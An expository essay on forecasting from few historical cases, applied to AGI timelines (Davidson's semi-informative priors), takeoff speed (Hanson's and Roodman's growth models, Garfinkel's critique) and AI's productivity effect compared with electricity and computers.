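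Weather forecasters have had far more cases to work with and still ran short. In analog forecasting, they search the records for a time when conditions looked like today's and predict that the weather will develop as it did then. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated how long it would take to find two patterns of air flow that match across the Northern Hemisphere to within measurement error. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), a post on a US government climate site, gives his answer as about 10³⁰ years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

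The wait is so long because matches become rarer with each feature added. Suppose one past case in ten resembles the present in any given feature, and the features are independent. In a record of 100 cases, about ten will match on one chosen feature and about one will match on two. The chance that at least one case matches on three is roughly 1 in 10. Finding a match on thirty features would take about 10³⁰ cases. Matches over a small area, or on only two or three features, are much easier to find.

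*The prediction of future from the past* connects this limit to Kac's lemma, a mathematical result. The smaller the share of its time a system spends in a state, the longer it takes on average to return there. A state that makes up a millionth of the system's history comes back on average once in a million steps. The relevant number of features is the number that can vary separately, so two that always move together count as one.

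Past cases can predict poorly even when they only have to match loosely on a single feature. In September 2014, forecasters wanted to know whether an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, was about to begin. The climate post compared sea temperatures over the previous 13 months with those in every year since 1950 and chose the six closest years. An El Niño followed in three of the six. The range of outcomes was a little narrower than for years picked at random, but wider than the range from the best forecasting models. By then, meteorologists had largely replaced analog systems, which forecast from similar past cases, with such models.

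A near match to a past case may be more useful in economics than in weather forecasting, because small differences grow quickly in the atmosphere and the ocean. A national economy changes more slowly, and its growth rate is usually similar from one year to the next. Meteorologists could also replace analogs with models based on well-tested physics. AI forecasters have no equally reliable alternative, so poor matches may still be among the best evidence they have.

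A forecaster with only a few historical cases quickly runs out of matches. Farming and industry match AI as new ways of producing things, but no past case matches once the forecaster also requires that the technology could do research. Meteorologists can partly avoid this problem by blending many past weather maps into one that looks like today's. Blending helps little with AI, because a weighted average of three cases can generally match only two features exactly.

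### Counting the years without success

Another way around the shortage of cases is to count failures. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by treating each year of AI research as an attempt to build it. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had been in isolation since 1956, learning only how much work was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

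The Dartmouth conference of 1956 is the usual starting date for AI research, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years. Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. If that year fails too, the chance falls to 1/67, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years to the end of 2036 is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20 percent.

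Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The ten-year chance falls to 83 percent if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99 percent if each lasts a month.

His solution was to choose the chance of success in the first year separately, and to call it the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, and the prior contains one imaginary success as Laplace's does, then:

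chance of success in the next m years = m ÷ (N + failed years + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, the first-trial probability is 1/300 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or about 4 percent. Replacing Beta(1, 1) with Beta(1, 299) is the same kind of change as replacing it with Beta(1, 9), but larger. The Beta(1, 299) prior implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

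The 64 failures reduce the chance of success in a 16-year period from 94 percent to 20 percent under Laplace's rule, but only from 5.1 percent to 4.2 percent when the first-trial probability is 1/300. The argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for decades is therefore weak. An estimate as low as 1 percent has to come mainly from believing at the outset that AGI was extremely hard.

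### Where the 1/300 came from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability:

| Reference class | What it suggests per year | How informative Davidson thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
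| Possible high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The first class contained 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. He lowered his cautious estimate because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. For the second class, which is closest to the usual analogs for AI, he assumed just two transformative events in all of history. The third was a check against absurd results, since a method that gave every ambitious project a high chance of success would predict several world-changing technologies each decade. The data were best for the conjectures, which resembled AGI least.

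He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for the first-trial probability was 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The starting date matters less if early years count for less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 2000 gives 4.8 percent. One could instead count from 5000 B.C., arguing that people have tried to automate work since then, and this gives 0.2 percent if every year counts equally. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, and when Davidson gave early years less weight to reflect this, the result rose to about 3 percent.

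### Are years really trials?

The most obvious objection is that researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1997, yet the basic model makes the first year the most likely one. Davidson tested versions in which AGI required several separate achievements. He kept the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25 percent, which is what a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two required achievements, and to 6.9 percent with a hundred, because the probability moved from the early years to later ones.

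This reply works only for someone who has no idea how many achievements are still missing. If three independent ones were missing in 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20 percent chance by 2036, the chance of all three by then would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The method is designed to avoid estimating how many are missing, because that requires a judgment about the state of AI.

The amount of work done on AI also varies from year to year, so Davidson tried two other definitions of a trial: a 1 percent increase in all the research ever done on AI, and a 1 percent increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials would take place before 2036. His central estimate rose from 4 percent to 8 percent with research trials, and to 15 percent with computing trials.

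Davidson's overall central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. It combined the three kinds of trial and a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, using weights he chose by intuition. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) reports that the forecast reaches only about 11 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2100. Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for future work.

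### What has happened since 2021

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, with ten left before the end of 2036. The simple calculations then give 10/81, or 12 percent, under Laplace's rule and 10/379, or 2.6 percent, with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Davidson calculated in advance that his central estimate of 8 percent would drop to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

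Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Of his two assumptions about computing, the one he called conservative was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than that. If trials are defined by computing, they have therefore happened much faster than that assumption allowed, which raises both the number of failures so far and the number of attempts still to come.

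AI's abilities have also grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

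The person in isolation would know none of this and would have lowered the estimate every year. Davidson listed as a weakness that the method ignores evidence about how close AI is to AGI, and he offered the result as a starting point to combine with such evidence. In 2021 he expected this omission to make the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. The method now also ignores several years of rapid progress.

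People who do use that evidence give much earlier dates, though they still disagree widely. Lee (2026) compares several forecasts in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. A panel of experts and superforecasters surveyed in the spring of 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which they defined as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 but does not define the term, so Lee doubts that anyone will be able to say whether the prediction came true.

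## Worked case: farming, industry and the speed of takeoff

Earlier changes in economic growth offer evidence about how long the world economy will take to double if AI speeds it up. Hanson's model treats these changes as a few separate jumps and produces a surprisingly precise estimate. Other researchers see a single long acceleration in the same history, and some see neither pattern.

### Two ways to join the growth modes

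Hanson began with a series of output estimates by the economist Brad De Long. De Long could infer output from population because income per person barely changed for most of history. For the time before 10,000 B.C., Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 B.C. The resulting series has 54 data points, and all but those two fall within the last 12,000 years.

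Hanson then had to decide how one growth mode gives way to the next. The simpler way is to add them. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, each growing at its own steady rate, then:

output = x + y

The other way is a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. The overall growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by xᵃ and yᵃ, so a higher value of a makes the switch sharper. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, so a mode ten times as large as the other gets about 250 times the weight, and the economy switches quickly. For the change from farming to industry he estimated 0.094, which gives the larger mode only 1.24 times the weight, and the change takes centuries. He attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing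 for the same land, while farming and industry complemented each other.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Halvings | Doubling time, CES model | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 7.2 | 224,000 years | 7.3 |
| Farming | 860 years | 8.1 | 909 years | 7.9 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 3.9 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1.9 | 6.3 years | 7.2 |

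The "halvings" are the number of times the doubling time halved when the new mode arrived. In the CES model, industry's 7.2 halvings mean growth about 150 times faster than under farming. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the unnamed mode, which seems to be included only because a plain sum can't otherwise describe a slow transition.

The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit about equally well. The average error is 1.8 percent for the sum and 1.7 percent for the CES model, which Hanson prefers.

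### From past speed-ups to the next doubling time

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones. In the CES model the calculation is:

next doubling time = 6.3 years ÷ 2^(number of halvings)

Using 7.9, 7.3 and 7.2 halvings in turn gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

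A predictive interval shows how much less certain the forecast should be. The three speed-ups have a mean of 7.47 halvings and a standard deviation of 0.38. With three cases, the 95 percent interval extends 5.0 standard deviations on either side of the mean, from 5.6 to 9.3 halvings. The next doubling time would be between half a week and seven weeks. This range is wider than Hanson's, but even seven weeks would be very fast.

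The four-term model gives a very different result. Its speed-ups of 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 halvings have a standard deviation of 2.9, and its current doubling time is 15 years. The 95 percent interval for the next doubling time runs from about three hours to 480 years, and the probability of growth slower than today's is about 1 in 10. Hanson's sample values from this model were 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

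Two smaller choices also matter. One is whether to keep the first speed-up, which compares the output of human hunters with the size of the largest animal brains. Hanson concedes that the two are not directly comparable, but dropping this speed-up leaves only two cases. The other is whether to treat the last two speed-ups in the four-term model as a single industrial revolution and merge them into one speed-up of 5.8 halvings.

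| Model | Speed-ups used, in halvings | 95 percent interval for the next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| CES | 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | Half a week to 7 weeks |
| CES without animal brains | 7.9, 7.2 | 1.4 hours to 7 years |
| Four-term sum | 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 3 hours to 480 years |
| Four-term sum with industry merged | 7.2, 8.1, 5.8 | 19 hours to 6 years |

The ends of the first interval differ by a factor of about 14, and those of the third by a factor of about 1.5 million. The choice of model therefore matters far more than the sampling error within the CES model, and 54 data points can barely distinguish the models. Hanson's published estimate also changed with the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) gave a next doubling time of between one month and four years, and later versions of the model gave "weeks".

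All four intervals also assume that another growth mode will arrive. They give no probability that it will.

### When the next mode would arrive

Hanson estimated the date of the next change from how much the economy had grown under each mode before another took over. If industry lasts through as many doublings of the economy as an earlier mode did, the four-term model puts the next change in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. The CES model gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and a different way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Three of these ten dates had already passed when Hanson published them in 2000.

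Hanson also tested the models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The four-term model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth because it expected industry to become dominant around 2060, whereas fitting it to the full data gave a date of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years with the pre-1900 data to 6.3 with the full data. Neither estimate can be checked against history, because the world economy has never sustained growth that fast.

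The world economy has grown more slowly since 2000 than the CES formula implies. According to the formula, it should have been doubling about every 13 years during the first two decades of this century, with the doubling time later falling to 6.3 years. The economist David Roodman estimates that the actual doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. This makes it harder to justify starting the calculation from 6.3 years. Starting from 19 years with the same three speed-ups would triple every doubling time in the forecast, to between about four and seven weeks.

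In the model, a change comes with little warning. In Hanson's example, the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041. That year it raises the growth rate by 6 percent, say from 4 percent a year to 4.24 percent, an increase that is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

### One long acceleration

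The alternative to separate growth modes is superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. Their equation was:

growth rate = s × (population)ᴮ

Here s is a constant and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, a larger population grows faster, for example because more people make more inventions and everyone can copy them.

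Von Foerster's estimate of B was close to 1. With that value, the projected population doubles each time the time left until Friday, 13 November 2026 is cut in half, and it becomes infinite on that date.

Von Foerster's predicted doomsday, 13 November 2026, passed last month with a little over 8 billion people alive. The prediction's stated margin of error was five and a half years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the population scientist Joel Cohen, who explains that the day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. *Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect people to multiply without limit.

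The equation's failure is still instructive because its projections held up for so long. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, with 66 years to go, so the equation gave about 6 billion for 1993 and 12 billion for 2010. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Cohen's explanation for the later failure is that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The margin of five and a half years covered only errors in fitting the curve, not changes in how people behave.

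### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to world output and added randomness. In the model, random shocks occur continuously and affect later growth, so an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Actual history is then one of many that the same process could have produced. Most of the actual output figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier figures.

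Using data back to 10,000 B.C., Roodman estimated a scale effect of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent, so each doubling takes less time than the last and output becomes infinite in a finite time. The median year for this "explosion" is 2047.

Without the random shocks, the equation gives a simple rule for the time remaining:

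years until explosion = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

At a growth rate of 7 percent, this is 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.07), or 26 years. Counting from 2019 gives 2045, close to Roodman's median. But Davidson pointed out in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization where Roodman also worked, that models of this kind typically imply a current growth rate of about 7 percent, while the actual rate over the previous 20 years was about 3.5 percent. At 3.5 percent, the rule gives 52 years, or 2071. Davidson built a version tied to the actual growth rate, which delayed very fast growth by about 40 years.

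Roodman's model also gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that no explosion will ever happen. This figure assumes that the equation is right, that it will stay right forever and that the best estimate of B is exact.

Even the last assumption fails at this level of precision. The estimate of B is 11 standard errors above zero, and on a bell curve the chance of an error that large is about 10⁻²⁸. That is tiny, but it is 10⁴¹ times as large as 10⁻⁶⁹. Doubt about the equation itself matters much more. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure of the model and thinks that, if the model is wrong, there is an even chance of no explosion. The overall chance of no explosion is then:

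0.9 × 10⁻⁶⁹ + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent

The model contributes practically nothing to the 5 percent, which comes entirely from the forecaster's doubt about it.

Roodman does not take the infinity literally either, since it is physically impossible. He suggests that output may still increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or may collapse if growth destroys something the economy depends on. Either way, he thinks the world economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. In standard models, if people, capital and technology all respond to output, growth almost never settles at a constant rate unless the economist assumes that it does.

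### Garfinkel's objection to the data

Both models depend on figures for periods before anyone kept count. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the sources of these figures. An influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer had found that population growth rose in proportion to population over most of human history. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 B.C. to 400 B.C. to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

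Garfinkel also looked at newer evidence, including archaeological datasets that use radiocarbon dates to track population. The better-grounded sources gave weak evidence against the idea that growth was speeding up before modern times. When he estimated the scale effect from population figures up to 1700, the result lay anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5, where zero would mean ordinary exponential growth. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that a single transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

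The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data and illustrated how much depends on the population estimate for A.D. 1. If population grew fivefold between A.D. 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced about 13,000-fold growth. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for A.D. 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is plausible, so the data would no longer be evidence of an early acceleration.

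Christiano did not think this favored separate growth modes. Discarding the doubtful figures removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, but it leaves the much faster growth of recent centuries, when the data are better. A model with three separate modes has more adjustable parameters and still fits the years after 1500 poorly. He also observed that people take the idea of distinct revolutions seriously largely because of historical tradition, which relies on the same kind of guesswork.

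Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a neat sum of two curves. Much of the population growth after 1500 probably came from an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and corn from the Americas. He also thought farming and industrial societies differed too deeply in their energy sources, institutions and use of research for one equation to describe both.

Roodman replied in part that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the scale effect was 1, as Kremer found, even though any value above 0 leads to an explosion if the trend continues. Roodman also wanted a precise account of the random errors, because without one nobody can say how much better one curve fits than another.

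Roodman's own results supported Garfinkel on another point. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave a probability of roughly 10 percent to output at least as high as the actual figure for 1820, which is mild evidence of a distinct industrial jump. Roodman agreed that growth may have come in episodes, but doubted that this alone should make an explosion seem less likely. Hanson's reasoning, carried further, implies that the jump after the next one could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds, so episodic growth would also end in an explosion.

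Later work has not settled the matter. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) gives no considered view, though a rough plot put the industrial revolution almost exactly on the earlier trend. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Yakovenko refitted population data from 10,000 B.C. to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years, and that growth then accelerated gradually, and again around 1700. This looks like a mixture of the two accounts, although the early part relies on the kind of data that Garfinkel distrusts.

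### Why the acceleration stopped

A causal explanation could show which trend to extend. Davidson favors one based on a feedback loop, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea, so doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output even without new ideas. If the stock of ideas doubles as well, output more than doubles.

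Kremer's paper contains some independent evidence for this loop. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 B.C. In 1500, their order by level of technology exactly matched their order by initial population. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. But there were only five regions, and they also differed in land area and climate, so the loop is not the only possible explanation.

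Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. More output no longer led to more people, so the feedback loop stopped. This would explain why von Foerster's equation failed and why income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily instead of accelerating. If Davidson is right, the slowdown isn't evidence against the earlier trend.

AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Many standard growth models predict that growth would then accelerate, even if ideas become harder to find. This forecast depends on AI being able to do almost all the work, including research, because a few essential tasks that only people can do might hold back everything else.

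Davidson also gives an argument, which he calls the "ignorance story", for people who trust none of these models. Growth has increased greatly in the past, and nobody fully understands why, so it would be strange to rule out another increase. This is a reply to the objection that annual growth of 30 percent, his threshold for "explosive growth", is far above any rate the world has seen. Growth of 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent in 1900 also exceeded all earlier rates, so someone who always ruled out unprecedented growth would have been wrong both times.

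The argument is a reason to reject a probability near zero, but it isn't enough to settle on a specific one. The same ignorance is also a reason to allow for growth slowing down or collapsing, and Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible. His own estimate for explosive growth by 2100 uses judgments about AI. He gave a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and a more than one-third chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying these gives a probability of more than 10 percent. Elsewhere in the same report, he put the probability at about 30 percent.

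Economists in a survey that Davidson reviewed were far more skeptical. They all saw at least a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year through 2100. The organizers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the previous 10,000 years, and had not asked about advanced AI. This survey design may have lowered their estimates, but the experts may also have considered the recent data more relevant.

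### Growth by addition

The most recent challenge is to the assumption that steady growth is exponential at all. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied total factor productivity, the same measure as in Philippon's earlier model. (This is Callum Jones, not the growth economist Charles Jones.) They compared two rules:

exponential: next year's productivity = this year's × (1 + g)

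additive: next year's productivity = this year's + b

They set US productivity in 1947 at 1 and found that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That increase was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only 1.25 percent 40 years later, when productivity had doubled. They then fitted an exponential rule and an additive rule to the years 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict 1984 to 2019. The exponential rule overshot badly, while the additive rule stayed close to the actual path.

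They also ran a longer test that began in 1890 with a 90 percent prior on the exponential rule. By 2022, the data had shifted almost all the probability to the additive rule. The additive rule also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined, where the exponential rule's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger.

If productivity grows by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage, it doesn't double at a steady rate in Hanson's industrial mode, and extending that mode at a constant percentage rate will overstate future growth. Without some new break, productivity growth should keep falling slowly in percentage terms. Output need not follow the same pattern, because it also depends on population and capital.

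Productivity growth sometimes breaks from its earlier pattern. Around 1930 the yearly increment in US productivity began to rise, and by 1950 it was about three and a half times as large as before. Neither rule could have predicted this, and both produced forecasts for the 1950s that were too low. China had a similar break around 1980, when its stagnant productivity began to grow strongly, and there the test did not clearly favor either rule.

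These breaks are much smaller than Hanson's jumps of more than a hundredfold, partly because Jones and colleagues measure something narrower over a much shorter time. Their US data start after fertility had begun to fall and end before AI could do much research. The data are therefore strong evidence about growth when people come up with the ideas and rising output doesn't lead to more people, but they can't show what would happen if AI restored the loop from output to more ideas.

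### What the growth record supports

Despite these disputes, it remains true that growth has changed greatly before. On the usual figures, the world economy's growth rate rose from about 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent over thousands of years, and then to 3 percent in a few hundred. Garfinkel distrusts the early figures but still thinks that two past jumps would give better than even odds of at least one more. That estimate has no deadline, so it allows for centuries without another jump.

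*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, concludes that even if the evidence for continuous acceleration did not hold up, a series of growth modes would still make a dramatic acceleration this century plausible. The post considers this case somewhat weaker, because there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern.

The history therefore gives a forecaster good reason to reject the claim that growth can't become much faster, but very little help in predicting when it might accelerate or by how much. Hanson's dates range from 1963 to 2162, and correcting the starting growth rate in Roodman's equation moves the explosion from 2045 to 2071. The additive rule predicts no acceleration until another break comes. A forecaster who quotes "two weeks" or "2047" should name the model in the same sentence and give a rival model's prediction.

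To forecast the speed of an AI takeoff, it is more useful to ask what would have to grow. Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. While it is small, it hardly affects total growth. Once it makes up 10 percent of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. He thought even this would probably fall short of a fast takeoff by his own definition, because the automated part would still depend on the rest of the economy. How quickly the automated part can double and how long the rest can hold it back are questions about AI that we cannot answer by studying farming and industry.

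## Worked case: electricity, computers and AI's economic effect

To forecast how many percentage points AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade, economists mostly compare AI with electricity and computers rather than with farming and industry.

### Why the dynamo took so long

American manufacturers gained little from electricity for about thirty years, then a great deal within ten. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that factory output per unit of labor and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year at first, and by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

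Factory owners took up electric power in stages. At first they could replace the steam engine with a large electric motor and keep the long central shaft, but this brought so little benefit that many still chose steam until about 1910, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. The next stage was group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a few related machines. Owners often just added these motors to their existing equipment. The last stage was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and made the shafts unnecessary.

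Unit drive eliminated the heavy overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-story structure. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials no longer traveled back and forth, and they could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) considers the extra output from the same labor and equipment more important than the energy saved.

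The main reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked, and it did not pay to replace them. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until large regional power stations brought the price down after about 1914. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive. Electricity supplied just over half of the power used in manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

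Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was one candidate, but the labor market was also changing. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think electricity and these labor market changes together produced the surge, so a forecaster who attributes all of it to electricity will expect too much from the next technology.

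Other countries electrified their factories at about the same time, with very different results. These are growth rates of total factor productivity in manufacturing, in percent a year:

| Country | Before | During the surge | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 (1909–1919) | 5.3 (1919–1929) | 5.1 |
| Japan | 2.2 (1908–1920) | 4.3 (1920–1930) | 2.1 |
| Britain | 0.6 (1873–1913) | 1.9 (1924–1937) | 1.3 |

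By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones, yet the rise in Britain was only a quarter as large. David and Wright point to American managers' experience with high wages and to American high schools, which produced workers who could learn new routines quickly. Britain's old apprenticeships were declining, and nothing had replaced them. Predicting what a country will gain from AI therefore takes more than knowing how widely it will be used.

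### What David predicted for computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered in a 1990 essay that compared the computer with the dynamo. He argued that an economy takes a long time to reorganize around such a technology, so weak productivity figures were no reason to dismiss computers. In the late 1980s American firms were roughly as far along in adopting computers as American factories had been with electricity in 1900.

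Productivity growth stayed weak for several more years. David (2000) noted in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that output per hour grew by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two points below the pace of 1950 to 1972. Growth had recently recovered to about 2 percent. David still called himself a "cautious optimist". He thought a strong revival might well come if firms and governments matched the new technology with training and reorganization, but did not think the market guaranteed one.

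He was right about the direction. US productivity growth rose from 1.4 percent a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007. It then fell to 1.0 percent, which was lower than before the boom. The surge of the 1920s began a period of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s, so anyone who expected computers to produce a similarly long period of growth was wrong.

The dates did not match either. If firms in the late 1980s were at the stage factories had reached in 1900, their productivity surge should have begun about 19 years later, around 2007. It began in 1996 and had ended by 2008. David and Wright had warned against this sort of calculation. They thought the dynamo's history showed that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge had to come, or when.

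One explanation for the slow start is the design of early computers and how firms used them. In the 1970s, some companies sold computers built for a single task, such as word processing. Personal computers replaced these machines in the 1980s because they could run new software, but they helped individuals more than they changed how groups worked. Large firms often used them as terminals for an existing mainframe, much as factory owners had attached electric motors to their old shafts.

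Economists disagree about why the boom ended. Aghion and Bunel mention three explanations: statisticians missed some of the gains, the newer digital products mostly improved entertainment, and a few giant companies grew so dominant that they discouraged innovative rivals. The third worries them most for AI, because the same companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI developers need.

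### Aghion and Bunel's forecast

Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI will raise productivity growth by as much as electricity or computing did. Their figures are for output per hour, in percent a year:

| Wave | Before | During | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8 (1899–1913) | 3.1 (1921–1932) | 1.4 (1933–1938) | 1.3 |
| Computing in the United States | 1.4 (1984–1995) | 2.2 (1996–2007) | 1.0 (2008–2017) | 0.8 |

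The analysis leaves out 1914 to 1920 because of the First World War. If AI added 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour for ten years, output per hour would end up about 8 to 14 percent higher than without AI. In this forecast, the extra growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI.

The range from 0.8 to 1.3 is bounded by the values from two cases, and a third case from the same process has only a 1 in 3 chance of falling between them.

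A predictive interval is far wider. The two rises have a mean of 1.05 points and a standard deviation of 0.35. With two cases, the 95 percent interval extends 15.6 standard deviations to either side of the mean, from about −4.5 to +6.6 points. The 50 percent interval for AI's effect runs from 0.6 to 1.5 points.

Hardly anyone believes that AI will lower annual productivity growth by 4.5 points, but the upper end of the range, a 6.6-point increase, is harder to dismiss. If output per hour would otherwise grow by 1.5 percent a year, that increase would make it more than double in a decade.

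The rises also depend on the baseline. Growth was lower after each wave than before it, so something else may already have been slowing the economy while the technology spread. Comparing each wave with the average of the periods before and after it gives rises of 1.5 and 1.0 points.

### Other countries and other starting dates

Aghion and Bunel used Europe as their case for electricity and the United States as their case for computers. Productivity growth in Western Europe slowed during the American computer boom, although European firms were buying computers too. A forecaster who used Europe for both technologies would have one case in which productivity growth rose and one in which it fell.

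Britain is another possible comparison. David and Wright report that total factor productivity across the British economy grew by 0.45 percent a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 0.70 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, a rise of only 0.25 percentage points. This measure differs from output per hour, so the comparison is rough.

| Cases | Rises in points | Average | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
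| Electricity in Europe, computing in the United States | 1.3 and 0.8 | 1.05 | −4.5 to 6.6 |
| Electricity in Britain, computing in the United States | 0.25 and 0.8 | 0.5 | −5.5 to 6.6 |
| Electricity in Europe, computing in Europe (assumed) | 1.3 and −0.5 | 0.4 | −19 to 20 |

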